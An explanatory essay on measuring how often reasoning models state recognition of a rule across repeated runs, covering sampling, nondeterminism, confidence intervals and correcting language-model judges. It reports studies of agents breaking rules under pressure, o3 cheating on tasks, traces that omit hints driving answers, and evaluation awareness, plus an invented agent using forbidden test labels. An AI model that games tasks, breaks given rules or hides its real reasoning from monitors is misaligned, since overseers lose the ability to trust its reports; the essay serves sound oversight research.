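# One reasoning trace as a sample: what repeated runs show about whether a language model recognized a norm

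## What a reasoning trace is and why one is not enough

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working before it answers a question or takes an action. This working is called a reasoning trace, or trace for short, and much of the literature calls it the chain of thought. Ordinary language models will also work step by step if a user asks them to, but developers explicitly train reasoning models to reason at length in text before they act (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, 2025).

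The input is everything the model receives before it starts to write: instructions, task, files and earlier conversation. A run is one complete generation from an input, and it produces one trace and one answer or course of action. Anyone with access to the model can run it again on the same input, and the new trace will usually differ from the old one.

Many inputs contain a norm, meaning a rule, an instruction or an evident intention of the user or developer that bears on what the model should do. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents, which are language models that act through software tools, on realistic cases in simulated organizations, where an agent could finish the assigned job only by breaking a rule. For example, a finance procedure might require two signatures before a payment, while the payment tool showed that one was missing. The researchers pressed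 the agents to keep going until the job was done, then examined 98 runs in which an agent broke a rule from an internal document. In 87 of them, the agent had written the rule down in its reasoning before acting.

Stated recognition is a passage in a trace where the agent says that an action would break the norm. This is slightly narrower than what Lee and colleagues counted, since an agent can copy out a rule and then conclude that the rule does not cover its case. A person or, as in *Unfinished-Bench*, another language model has to decide which passages qualify, and some are hard to judge. For example, one agent that was about to use an emergency payment option first noted that, according to the documents, the option was meant for payments a bank had sent back. A lenient judge would count this as recognition because the violation is clearly enough implied, but a strict one could reject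 it because the agent never called its own action a violation.

### Why people read traces as reports

Reasoning traces are appealing partly because they are in ordinary language, come before the action, and are sometimes startlingly frank. Korbak and colleagues note that when models exploit flaws in their tests or manipulate data, their traces often contain lines such as "Let's hack".

There is also a technical argument that the trace must contain some of the reasoning behind the answer when a task is hard enough. Nearly all leading language models are transformers, which can carry out only a limited number of sequential steps for each piece of text they produce. A longer chain of reasoning has to pass through the text already written, so the trace serves as working memory. It may still leave out the part of the reasoning an overseer would most like to see.

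Training is another reason to read the trace as well as the reply. Developers often reward a reasoning model for its final answer without directly rewarding or penalizing the trace, so a trace can contain things that training has taught the model to keep out of its replies. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, gave twelve reasoning models multiple-choice questions with misleading hints and collected 10,506 cases in which a model followed the hint to a wrong answer. In 62.7% of the cases with hints that the study classes as unethical, the model acknowledged the hint in the trace but not in the reply.

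Korbak and colleagues distinguish tasks on which a model needs to reason in text from tasks on which it only tends to, and they consider the tendency a less robust basis for oversight. Recognizing a norm probably belongs mostly in the second group. Planning a complicated fraud may take pages of reasoning, but noticing that a one-line rule forbids opening a file takes almost none, and a model could plausibly do it without writing anything.

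High rates of stated recognition are still common. Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, set up twelve models as purchasing chatbots. Each chatbot received an environmental regulation that favored certified vendors for large purchases, and a vendor list in which the certified vendors charged nearly double. The chatbots broke the regulation more than 6,000 times and cited it in their stated reasoning in 96% of those cases. The share of violations with no mention of the regulation ranged from 1.6% to 7.4% across models. The two models with the highest shares were also among the four that complied most often, so how often a model breaks a rule is a poor guide to whether it will mention the rule when it does. The study is only indirect evidence about traces, because the stated reasoning may be an explanation in the chatbot's reply, and two of the models ran with their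 reasoning mode off.

### Two separate reasons for doubt

A trace may be unfaithful. Faithfulness is the degree to which a trace reports the factors that produced the answer or action. The concept is older than reasoning models. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguished it from plausibility, or how convincing an explanation is to a human reader. They argued that people cannot judge faithfulness by reading an explanation, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. A careful paragraph about a rule may therefore convince a reader that the rule influenced the agent, but its carefulness is not evidence that the trace is faithful.

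Testing whether a trace is faithful requires an intervention. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) proposes a simple one, which is to change a step in the trace that ought to matter and see whether the answer changes as it should. If the answer hardly ever changes, the trace is weak evidence about how the model reached it. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) compared nine models and found that a model's internal state had often settled on an answer before the trace arrived at one, with more reasoning text after that point. A sentence about a norm in that later text could be accurate and still come too late to affect the answer.

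The most common test looks for omissions. A researcher adds a hint to a question, keeps the cases in which the hint changed the model's answer, and checks whether the trace mentions the hint. In Young's data, 11.8% of such cases contained no acknowledgment in either the trace or the reply. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that a trace compresses a lot of computation into a short text, so it will leave out some real influences. They would call such a trace incomplete before calling it unfaithful. This is a fair objection to treating every omission as misleading, but it is less useful to someone looking for stated recognition, because a trace that omits the rule for brevity looks just like one from a run in which the rule played no part.

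The other reason for doubt is that another run on the same input may produce a different trace, even if every trace is perfectly faithful. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, METR (2025), an organization that evaluates AI systems, reported running o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, 20 times on each of several versions of a programming task. In a version that presented the work as helping scientists with real-world research, o3 cheated in 14 of the 20 runs. METR counted cheating, not stated recognition, but the difficulty for a reader of one run is the same. Anyone who read only one of the other six runs would have got the wrong idea of what o3 usually did. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Thought Branches* that a single trace is an inadequate basis for interpreting a reasoning model.

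Reasoning traces can agree with one another and still be unfaithful. Zaman and Srivastava marked a suggested answer with black squares and drew 128 responses per question from each of three small models, keeping those in which the model switched to the marked answer. Drawing more responses barely raised the chance of finding even one that mentioned the squares, so the runs agreed in leaving out something that had changed the answer. When the hint was instead attributed to a Stanford professor, the chance of finding a mention of it approached 0.9 by 16 draws for one model. The three models were ordinary language models prompted to reason, however, and a reasoning model that Zaman and Srivastava tried later did mention the squares more often as the draws increased. Their automated judge also missed roughly two-thirds of genuine mentions (its recall was 31%).

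Traces can also vary from run to run without being unfaithful. Macar and colleagues had a small reasoning model decide whether to interview job candidates, using eight prompts on which its answer changed between runs. On average, it chose to interview 46.3% of the time. Some traces contained a remark that the candidate was overqualified, and after such a remark the chance of an interview reliably fell. So although the traces differed, the reason given in a trace did affect the decision in that run. The model might still have been responding to the candidate's apparent ethnicity or sex, which almost never appear in the traces. A trace can report one influence accurately and omit another, which is one reason to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, as Jacovi and Goldberg do.

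Two runs of a reasoning model on the same input may really reach the same answer by different routes, because the trace is part of the process that leads to the answer. Different explanations in the two traces are therefore not necessarily a sign of unfaithfulness. They would count against the explanations under an assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg found in earlier work, that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. That assumption makes sense for a system that processes each input in one fixed way, but it fits reasoning models badly.

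### An invented example and three questions

In an invented case, a user asks a coding agent to write a program that sorts customer complaints into categories. The agent's folder contains the test labels, the correct answers for the complaints that will be used to grade the program, and the user tells the agent that these labels are off limits. Researchers run the agent 20 times on this same input, with the following results.

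| | Used the labels | Did not use them | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace contains stated recognition | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Trace does not contain it | 8 | 5 | 13 |
| Total | 12 | 8 | 20 |

Suppose only one of these runs had taken place, and the agent had used the labels in it. An investigator would then have one of 12 possible traces. In 4 of them, a sentence acknowledges that the labels are forbidden, and the investigator is likely to report a knowing violation. The other 8 have no such sentence, and the investigator may well report an oversight. The two reports could therefore differ even though the agent, the instructions and the misconduct were the same.

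The first of three separate questions is whether the trace from a single run includes a statement recognizing the norm. A judge can answer this by reading the trace, although some passages are borderline. In the example, the answer is yes for seven runs and no for thirteen.

The statement rate, written p(x), is the probability that a run on input x will contain stated recognition. The 20 runs give an estimate of 7/20, or 0.35. A single trace cannot supply this rate, and even a large collection of traces may not. Lee and colleagues ran each combination of model, task and condition once, so their 87 out of 98 is an average over many different situations. That average is equally consistent with every input yielding the written rule in about nine runs out of ten and with most inputs always yielding it while a few never do. Their figure also covers only runs that ended in a violation, for which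 the matching figure in the invented example is 4 out of 12.

Whether the model recognized the norm is a question about the model rather than its text. The seven traces that state the norm suggest that it did, since an agent able to write the sentence evidently had the information. The other thirteen suggest that it did not, but a model may leave a norm unstated for more than one reason. METR ran into this problem with a task that allowed only a small set of programming operations. Models often used forbidden ones, and METR could not tell whether they had learned to break the instruction to score well or had forgotten it. A statement rate of 0.35 does not settle the question, partly because theories of belief disagree about what it would take for a model to recognize anything.

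The table also bears on whether the statement affects what the agent does. The agent used the labels in 57% of the runs with stated recognition and 62% of those without it. These rates look almost the same, but the groups are so small that one run going the other way would move the first figure by 14 percentage points. The runs with the statement may also differ from the rest in other ways.

### Recognizing a test and recognizing a norm

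Much of the evidence on how often a particular statement appears in traces, and what effect it has, concerns evaluation awareness, which is a model's recognition that it is being tested, whether or not the trace mentions it. Developers have a strong interest in this because test results are useless if a model behaves well only when tested. Statements about being tested and statements about norms can be studied with largely the same methods, but findings about one transfer less easily to the other.

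A model can often quote a norm from its input, but it usually has to infer a test from clues, such as an implausible company or a suspiciously neat dilemma. In the invented example, a trace could contain "this looks like a benchmark" and nothing about the labels being off limits, or the reverse. Under the judge instructions in *Value Leakage* (2026), counts of test recognition and norm recognition could differ widely. The judge counts any explicit mention of testing, simulation or an artificial scenario as evaluation awareness. A remark about guidelines also counts if the model connects it to being tested, as in "they're testing whether I'll follow my guidelines", but a plain statement that some action would break a rule does not.

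A norm counts against the forbidden action, whereas a suspicion of being tested could affect a model's conduct in different ways. It might make the model more careful, or it might lead the model to treat the task as a game in which unconventional solutions are part of the challenge, a possibility METR raises about its own tasks.

The measured rates can also differ widely. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports judge scores for 3,000 responses from each of six models on prompts from the MASK benchmark. For every model, at least 93.9% of responses showed no sign of evaluation awareness, and at most 0.2% showed explicit awareness or anything stronger. Lee and colleagues found the rule written out in 89% of the violations they sampled. This gap is reason enough not to use a rate measured for one kind of statement to estimate the other. It doesn't measure how much more readily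 models mention rules than tests, because the models, tasks and scoring all differ.

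## How the same input produces different traces

A language model writes its trace one token (a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark) at a time. *State over Tokens* (2025) points out that models generate the tokens of a trace in the same way as the tokens of an answer. Traces differ from run to run mainly because the software makes a random draw at every token, and each draw changes the text that all later draws depend on.

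### From scores to a drawn token

At each step the model processes the whole context, meaning the input plus everything it has written so far, and computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, use the standard form with a temperature:

P(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is the temperature, which is set by whoever runs the model. Lowering the temperature enlarges the differences between scores, and raising it shrinks them.

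Suppose the coding agent from the invented example has written "The folder also contains the test labels," and only three tokens have any real chance of coming next. The token "but" would lead to "but the user said they are off limits", and the other two would lead to different continuations.

| Next token | Score | T = 1 | T = 0.5 | T = 1 with top-p of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| so | 2 | 66.5% | 86.7% | 73.1% |
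| and | 1 | 24.5% | 11.7% | 26.9% |
| but | 0 | 9.0% | 1.6% | 0% |

The last column shows top-p truncation, also known as nucleus sampling. It keeps the smallest group of likeliest tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen threshold and discards the rest. The software then rescales the surviving probabilities so that they sum to one, as *Neural Bayesian Sequential Routing* (2026) describes. In the table, "so" and "and" together reach 91%, so a threshold of 0.9 removes "but" entirely, while a threshold of 0.95 would have kept it. (The p in "top-p" is unrelated to the statement rate p(x).)

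The software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities and adds it to the context. The model computes new scores from the longer text, and the cycle repeats until the run ends. After "but", the highest-scoring tokens will probably lead to something about the user's instruction, while after "so" they may lead to a plan for loading the labels.

A statement rate therefore depends on the sampling settings. Macar and colleagues used a temperature of 0.7 and a top-p of 0.95 in their blackmail experiments, while Wang and colleagues used a temperature of 1. In the table, the chance of reaching the statement through "but" ranges from zero to 9% with the same model and input. To measure how often a deployed agent states a norm, a researcher should use the deployment's settings and keep them fixed across runs.

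### The probability of a trace and the statement rate

The probability of a whole trace is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each calculated given the input and the tokens before it. *Training Large Language Models To Reason In Parallel With Global Forking Tokens* (2025) gives this in its standard form. For a trace r made of tokens r₁ to rₙ on input x:

P(r | x) = P(r₁ | x) × P(r₂ | x, r₁) × … × P(rₙ | x, r₁, …, rₙ₋₁)

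The probability of a trace is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. If a trace has 1,000 tokens and each had a 90% chance of coming next, the whole trace had a probability of about 1.7 × 10⁻⁴⁶. Long traces will therefore almost never repeat word for word, even when every token is likely, so failing to reproduce a trace exactly is no evidence that its content was a fluke.

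The statement rate avoids this problem because it adds up many traces. Let S be the set of all possible traces on input x that contain stated recognition. Then:

p(x) = Σ P(r | x), summed over every trace r in S

Traces containing "The user ruled these out" or "loading this file would go against my instructions" both belong to S, though the two phrases share almost no words. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) uses the same construction for scientific statements. It multiplies token probabilities to get the probability of each continuation, then groups continuations by meaning, with an extra category for those that express none of the meanings of interest. Here the judge does the grouping, so a stricter judge gives a smaller S and a lower rate.

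Nobody can compute this sum for a real trace, since the number of possible traces grows exponentially with length. Macar and colleagues call fully specifying the distribution intractable. Researchers instead run the model repeatedly and count the results, which gives an estimate with a margin of error.

A rate of 35% could come about in quite different ways. Suppose a trace has ten points at which the statement could appear, and at each of them, if it has not appeared already, it has a 4.2% chance. The chance that it never appears is 0.958¹⁰, or about 65%, so:

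p(x) = 1 − 0.958¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

If a trace has ten points at which the model could state the norm, each with an independent 4.2% chance, about 35% of traces will state it at least once. A trace with a single point at which the statement has a 35% chance would have the same rate. Counting statements cannot distinguish the two cases, but trace length would affect them differently. With twenty points at 4.2% each, the rate would rise to about 58%, although the model would be no more likely to mention the norm at any given point. Differences in statement rate between two models may therefore partly reflect how much they write.

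### Why a temperature-zero trace is not a summary

The softmax formula is undefined at a temperature of zero, so at that setting software picks the highest-scoring token every time, which is called greedy decoding. This removes the randomness of sampling, but the result may not represent the model's typical or considered view.

In the ten-point example, the likeliest continuation at every point leaves the statement out, so greedy decoding would never produce it, even though more than a third of sampled traces contain it. The error can also go the other way. Suppose the first token of a trace has three options, one with a 40% chance that always leads to stated recognition and two with 30% chances that never do. Greedy decoding would then produce the statement every time, although most sampled traces would lack it. If greedy decoding worked exactly as intended, the statement would appear in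 every run or in none, so repeated runs could not show how often it appears in sampled traces.

*The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) gives three similar examples, all from arithmetic word problems. In each, the greedy choice of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model, was a common word or punctuation mark, and the text that followed left out part of the problem. For example, a comma after "There are 4 friends" led to a solution that left out the birthday host, while "invited", the token ranked just below the comma, led to one that included the host. The examples are hand-picked and concern quantities rather than norms, but they show greedy decoding dropping a fact that the model was close to using.

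Larger experiments had similar results. Hammoud, Itani and Ghanem (2025), in *Beyond the Last Answer*, generated greedy traces on competition mathematics problems, cut each one at words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", and had the model finish the solution from every cut. On some problems, the original trace ended in a wrong answer while most of the continuations reached the right one. Taking the most frequent answer raised accuracy by up to 13 percentage points across seven models. Some of that gain may come from extra room for reasoning, because each continuation could use up to 8,192 new tokens.

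Greedy decoding can also change how well an agent performs. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents on 500 software issues, ten times per configuration. One agent, built on the model DeepSWE-preview, solved 31.4% of the issues at a temperature of 1 and 20.4% at a temperature of zero. Another, built on Devstral-2, solved about 64% both at zero and at its usual temperature, which was only 0.2. So a run at temperature zero may not resemble an agent's ordinary behavior, and checking whether it does requires sampling at the agent's usual settings.

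### Where traces part

Most draws, such as "folder" instead of "directory", probably don't affect whether a trace mentions a norm. Some draws matter far more, and Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) looked for them in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*. They studied GPT-3.5, an older model, and prompted it to reason step by step on most of their tasks. They went through one response to each question token by token. Wherever another token had at least a 5% chance, they substituted it, generated 30 continuations and recorded the final answers.

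In one response to a question about an actress, the most likely answer was the correct one, Robin Tunney, until the 34th token. At that token the model wrote "Mia", and almost all continuations from there answered Mia Sara, another actress. Less obvious tokens can also change the likely answer. In an arithmetic problem, it depended on whether the next token was an opening parenthesis or the word "by".

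Bigelow and colleagues detected at least one abrupt change of this kind in 63% of the questions on a letter-manipulation task and in none on a coin-flip task, with about 30 questions in each. But small chances also accumulated, much as they do in the ten-point example. The researchers estimated the chance that a response would reach its end without drawing a token that would have substantially shifted the distribution of answers, and the average ranged from 13% to 33% across seven tasks. Because they ignored alternatives with a probability below 5%, their method would have missed a series of them at 4.2% each.

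Reasoning models' uncertainty is similarly uneven from token to token. Wang and colleagues measured it with entropy, −Σ pⱼ log pⱼ, which is zero when one token is certain and grows as the probabilities spread out. In more than a million tokens written by Qwen3-8B on competition mathematics, about half had an entropy below 0.01. Only a fifth exceeded 0.672, which is close to the value for two equally likely tokens (0.693). *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Language Models via Reasoning Path Deviation Monitoring* (2026) found the same pattern in 45.9 million tokens from three other reasoning models, where the 60% of tokens with the lowest entropy contributed almost nothing to the total.

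Wang and colleagues call high-entropy tokens forks. Those in their data included "wait", "however", "unless" and "because", any of which could begin a sentence about a rule. *Demystifying Entropy-based Selection for Chain-of-Thought Compression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) finds no consensus in the literature on whether high entropy marks a real fork. *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that fewer than 10% of high-entropy tokens had a planning function and that most varied only the phrasing. In *Fork-Think with Confidence* (2026), by contrast, 83% of the forking points that the method selected on a mathematics test fell inside or right after a key reasoning step, often in the middle of an equation. Entropy can show that the next word was uncertain, but to learn whether the uncertainty mattered, someone has to continue the trace from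 the alternatives and read the results.

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, did this for whole sentences. They took 20 traces by a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model on hard mathematics problems and generated 100 continuations from each sentence. Sentences in which the model set a plan or expressed doubt about its earlier work shifted the final answers more than sentences in which it recalled facts or calculated. In one trace, the model had to work out how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It was heading for the wrong answer, 20, and its chance of reaching the right one, 19, fell steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12. In sentence 13, the model proposed converting the number to decimal first, and that chance rose sharply.

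Bogdan and colleagues chose problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, so they were looking where forks were likely. On an input where nearly every trace states the norm, there may be no important fork to find. They also tracked answers rather than stated recognition, so whether stated recognition usually enters a trace at a planning sentence, or as an aside that could have come anywhere, is a separate empirical question.

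### Randomness that remains at temperature zero

Identical inputs often give different outputs even under greedy decoding, which involves no random draw. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) reports that a large Qwen model, asked to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, produced 80 different texts. All 1,000 outputs were identical for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at the next token, where 992 continued by saying that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and 8 in "New York City".

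The cause is computer arithmetic. Computers store numbers to a limited precision and round after each operation, so the order of additions can affect the total. For example, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A server handles requests from many users in batches, and the batch size can change the order in which it adds up the numbers behind each token's score. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, which users cannot see or control. The resulting errors are small and usually change the greedy choice only where the top two scores are almost tied. Once the two runs choose different tokens, the rest of their texts can differ too.

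Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the relevant calculations so that batch size no longer affected them, and all 1,000 outputs then matched. The improved version was slower, taking 42 seconds on a test workload that had taken 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes building the same approach into SGLang, a widely used program for running models. Exact repetition is therefore possible, but only for someone who controls the software. It would not make a greedy trace any more representative, since repeating one path gives no information about the others. It is mainly useful here for replaying a run, because with ordinary software even a record of every random draw might not be enough to regenerate a trace.

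### Runs that stop sharing an input

Bjarnason and colleagues describe an agent's run as a sequence of steps in which the model receives a context, writes some reasoning and a tool call, and gets back a response from the environment, such as a file listing or an error message. All of this becomes part of the context for the next step. If the model writes g₁ at the first step and the environment returns e₁, the input to the second step is x followed by g₁ and e₁. Two runs that begin with the same x will therefore usually have different inputs by the second step.

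Runs tend to diverge early. For the DeepSWE-preview agent, the median pair of runs first differed at the fifth token after the shared prompt at a temperature of 1, and at the 56th at temperature zero. Bjarnason and colleagues examine one temperature-zero pair in which another agent had to change a component of Django, a web framework. The two traces were identical for 93 tokens, then one continued "Let me search for" and the other "Let me check". The first agent searched a single file and eventually inserted its code in the wrong place, while the second searched a whole directory, read more widely and solved the task. The two agents were reading different things after the traces split, but the choice of verb need not have caused the failure, since the runs had many later chances to diverge.

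Tools can also add variation. A web search may return different results, a program may time out on one run and finish on the next, and another user may edit a file between runs. Even when the documents stay fixed, an agent may find different ones from one run to the next. In *Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation*, Gupta, Bhatia and Li (2026) put 739 questions to a deployed assistant that searches product documentation, ten times each, without changing the model, tools, documents or settings. The assistant retrieved the correct page in at least one run for 69.4% of the questions, but in all ten runs for only 50.9%. So for nearly a fifth of the questions, some runs retrieved the correct page and others did not.

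Gupta and colleagues also compared pairs of runs that ended in different answers to find where they first differed. In 43.9% of these pairs, the first difference was in retrieval, most often in how many searches the assistant launched at the start. Another 17.0% first differed in their reasoning. These shares come from one system and depend on the similarity thresholds the researchers set, but they suggest that much of the variation in an agent's answers starts well before it writes them.

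This matters for stated recognition whenever the norm is in a document the agent has to find. In the invented example, the user puts the norm in the opening message, so every run contains it. Suppose instead that the norm appears only in a project file, and that the agent opens the file in 70% of runs and states the norm in half of those. The statement rate is again 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35, but now the agent never saw the norm in 30% of the runs. A judge who reads only the reasoning would count those runs together with the ones in which the agent read the norm but didn't state it.

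Longer tasks leave more room for such splits. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that operate business software, found the most variation between runs on complex tasks spanning several applications and the least on simple operations within a single application, which it attributes to the number of decision points. To compare what an agent writes at a later step under equal conditions, a researcher has to save the full context at that step, along with the state of the files and services the agent is using, and start every new run from there.

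## Estimating how often recognition is stated

Each run on a fixed input either contains stated recognition or does not, and the random draws in one run do not affect those in another. The number of runs out of n that contain a statement, k, therefore follows the binomial distribution, like the number of heads in n tosses of a biased coin. The natural estimate of the statement rate p(x) is k/n, which for the invented coding agent is 7/20, or 35%.

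The comparison with a coin holds only if researchers keep the runs independent. An agent that leaves notes in a shared folder changes the input to the next run. Software that reuses the same random seed may produce twenty near-copies of one trace. Researchers should also fix the number of runs in advance. Suppose an investigator reruns an agent until one trace contains an admission of the violation, then estimates the rate as one divided by the number of runs. If the true rate is 10%, these estimates average about 26%.

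### The margin of error after 20 runs

The usual 95% margin of error for a rate is 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), where p̂ is k/n. For 7 out of 20, this gives a range of 14% to 56%. The formula assumes that estimates from repeated experiments would form a bell curve, which is a poor assumption for small samples. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested the formula on simulated datasets of 3 to 100 results with known true rates. Even with 100 results, the usual 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one instead.

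The Wilson interval contains every candidate rate p that is compatible with the data, in the sense that k/n lies within 1.96 standard errors of p. The difference from the usual formula is that it calculates the standard error from p, not from the estimate. Solving for the two limits, with z = 1.96, gives:

(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For 7 out of 20, the interval is (0.35 + 0.096 ± 0.230) / 1.192, or about 18% to 57%. The invented table could plausibly have come from an agent that states the norm in fewer than one run in five, or from one that states it in more than half. With 35 statements in 100 runs, the interval would narrow to 26% to 45%. Narrowing it to about five percentage points either side would take roughly 350 runs.

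Another common way to get an interval is the bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the results and measures how much the estimate varies. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, warns against it for samples under 100. The paper's accompanying software does not report any statistics for fewer than 15 results, so 20 runs is close to the minimum.

### How little one trace fixes

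A Bayesian interval requires a prior, which describes how plausible each possible rate was before seeing the data. The simplest, a uniform prior, treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally plausible. Bowyer and colleagues show that after k statements in n runs, the updated distribution is Beta(1 + k, 1 + n − k). For 7 out of 20, the middle 95% of that distribution also runs from 18% to 57%.

The same method works for a single run. If the one trace contains stated recognition, the distribution is Beta(2, 1), and the probability that the statement rate is below some value t is t². The middle 95% therefore runs from √0.025, or 16%, to √0.975, or 99%. The rate still has a one-in-four chance of being below 50%, in which case most runs would not contain the statement.

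If the one trace does not contain the statement, the interval is the mirror image, from about 1% to 84%. An investigator with such a trace can't rule out that four runs in five would mention the norm. The prior also strongly influences these results, because there is only one observation. Someone who had already measured the rate on very similar inputs could reasonably use a narrower prior, but most of the precision would then come from those earlier measurements.

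### When no run contains the statement

If none of the runs contains the statement, the usual margin of error is zero, because p̂(1 − p̂) is zero. This would imply that 20 runs had proved the agent never states the norm. A more sensible approach is to find the highest rate at which 20 runs without a statement would still have a 5% chance of occurring:

(1 − p)²⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14

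This is a one-sided 95% upper bound on the rate. After one run without a statement, the bound is 95%, which rules out very little. After 100 such runs, it falls to about 3%, and 3/n is close enough for most purposes. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take 299 runs without a statement.

### Correcting for the judge's errors

These calculations assume that the judge labels every trace correctly, but a judge can miss a statement of recognition or report one that is not there. Sensitivity is the probability that the judge flags a trace that contains stated recognition, and specificity is the probability that it does not flag a trace without it. Researchers estimate both by having people label a set of traces, known as a calibration set, and comparing the judge's labels with theirs.

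The flagged traces are a mixture of real statements that the judge caught and false alarms:

observed rate = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

Collecting the terms in p gives:

observed rate = p × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity)

Solving for p gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which epidemiologists have used since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

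p = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the same derivation for language-model judges. If the judge in the invented example has a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.95, an observed rate of 35% becomes a corrected rate of (0.35 + 0.95 − 1) / 0.80, or 37.5%. An observed rate of 5% becomes zero, because a judge with this specificity would flag 5% of traces even if none contained a statement.

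Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) point out in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that an imperfect judge tends to overstate low rates and understate high ones. For this judge, the two kinds of error cancel at a true rate of 25%. The judge would report 13% on average if the true rate were 10%, and 53% if it were 60%.

These error rates are realistic for a good judge. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a judge to decide whether pairs of comments on scientific papers were similar, and measured its sensitivity as 61/70 (0.87) and its specificity as 91/94 (0.97). It applied the Rogan–Gladen correction and set the corrected rate to zero whenever the observed rate was below the judge's false-alarm rate of 3.2%.

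The correction widens the interval. If the sensitivity and specificity were known exactly, the Wilson limits of 18% and 57% would become 16% and 65%. In practice they are estimates too, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues give a formula that includes this uncertainty. If the judge had correctly classified 34 of 40 traces that people labeled as containing the statement, and 38 of 40 that they labeled as lacking it, the interval for the 20 runs would be about 13% to 67%. If the researchers ran the agent 1,000 times and the judge still flagged 35%, the interval would be 28% to 46%, compared with 32% to 38% for a perfect judge. With that many runs, most of the uncertainty comes from the 80 human labels, so more runs would barely narrow the interval.

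### Where the correction fails

The correction can give impossible values when the calibration set is too small. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used a judge to check whether titles recommended by language models were in a catalog. For one film catalog, specificity was estimated from only three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero.

When a judge flags nothing, the formula returns zero or a negative number whatever the true rate is. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes this happening with a judge that monitored transaction agents and caught only about a fifth of their faults. It is still possible to calculate an upper bound, because the true rate cannot exceed the observed rate divided by the judge's sensitivity. The 14% bound from 20 runs rises to 16% with a sensitivity of 0.85 and to 70% with a sensitivity of 0.2, so a result of zero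 from a judge with the lower sensitivity is almost useless.

Even if a judge flags some traces, it may be too inaccurate for the formula to correct its observed rate reliably. The formula's denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, is called Youden's J, and the correction multiplies any error in the observed rate by 1/J. For the judge in the invented example, J is 0.80, so the factor is 1.25. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured J for a judge grading two models' answers to biology questions. J was 0.38 for one model and 0.09 for the other, and a J of 0.09 would multiply errors by about 11.

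Fiedler also shows that researchers who measure a judge's error rates on one model and reuse them for another can get the comparison backward. In the biology case, the corrected estimate favored the worse model with high confidence. The same could happen with stated recognition, because a judge calibrated on a model that writes "this violates the policy" may miss most of the statements of a model that writes "not supposed to, but". A fair comparison would require human labels for both models.

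Prediction-powered inference uses a person's labels on a random sample of the runs to correct the judge's labels on all of them, without dividing by J. Suppose the judge flags 35% of 200 runs. In a random 50 of them, the person finds the statement in 40% and the judge flags 36%. The simplest form of the method adds the difference between the judge's two rates to the person's rate, giving 40 + 35 − 36 = 39%. More refined versions give the judge's labels less weight when they are less informative. In Fiedler's simulations, one such version stayed accurate even with poor judges.

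Lee, Zeng and colleagues object that prediction-powered inference can be biased when the labeled cases differ from the rest, whereas the Rogan–Gladen correction remains valid as long as the judge's error rates stay the same. That is a strong reason to prefer Rogan–Gladen when the human labels come from elsewhere. For repeated runs of one model on one input, a researcher can draw the sample for labeling from those runs, and prediction-powered inference then seems safer.

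Judge scores may need correction even when they agree closely with human scores. Arawjo found that tests on uncorrected judge scores could produce spurious differences between groups even when agreement was high. For many measures of agreement on numerical scores, the risk was greatest when agreement was almost perfect. A judge can also estimate a rate well while making many mistakes on individual traces. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, the judge made 8 false positives and 16 false negatives. These partly canceled, so the estimated rate was only four percentage points too low. Such a judge would be acceptable for estimating p(x), but not for deciding whether a particular trace contains the statement.

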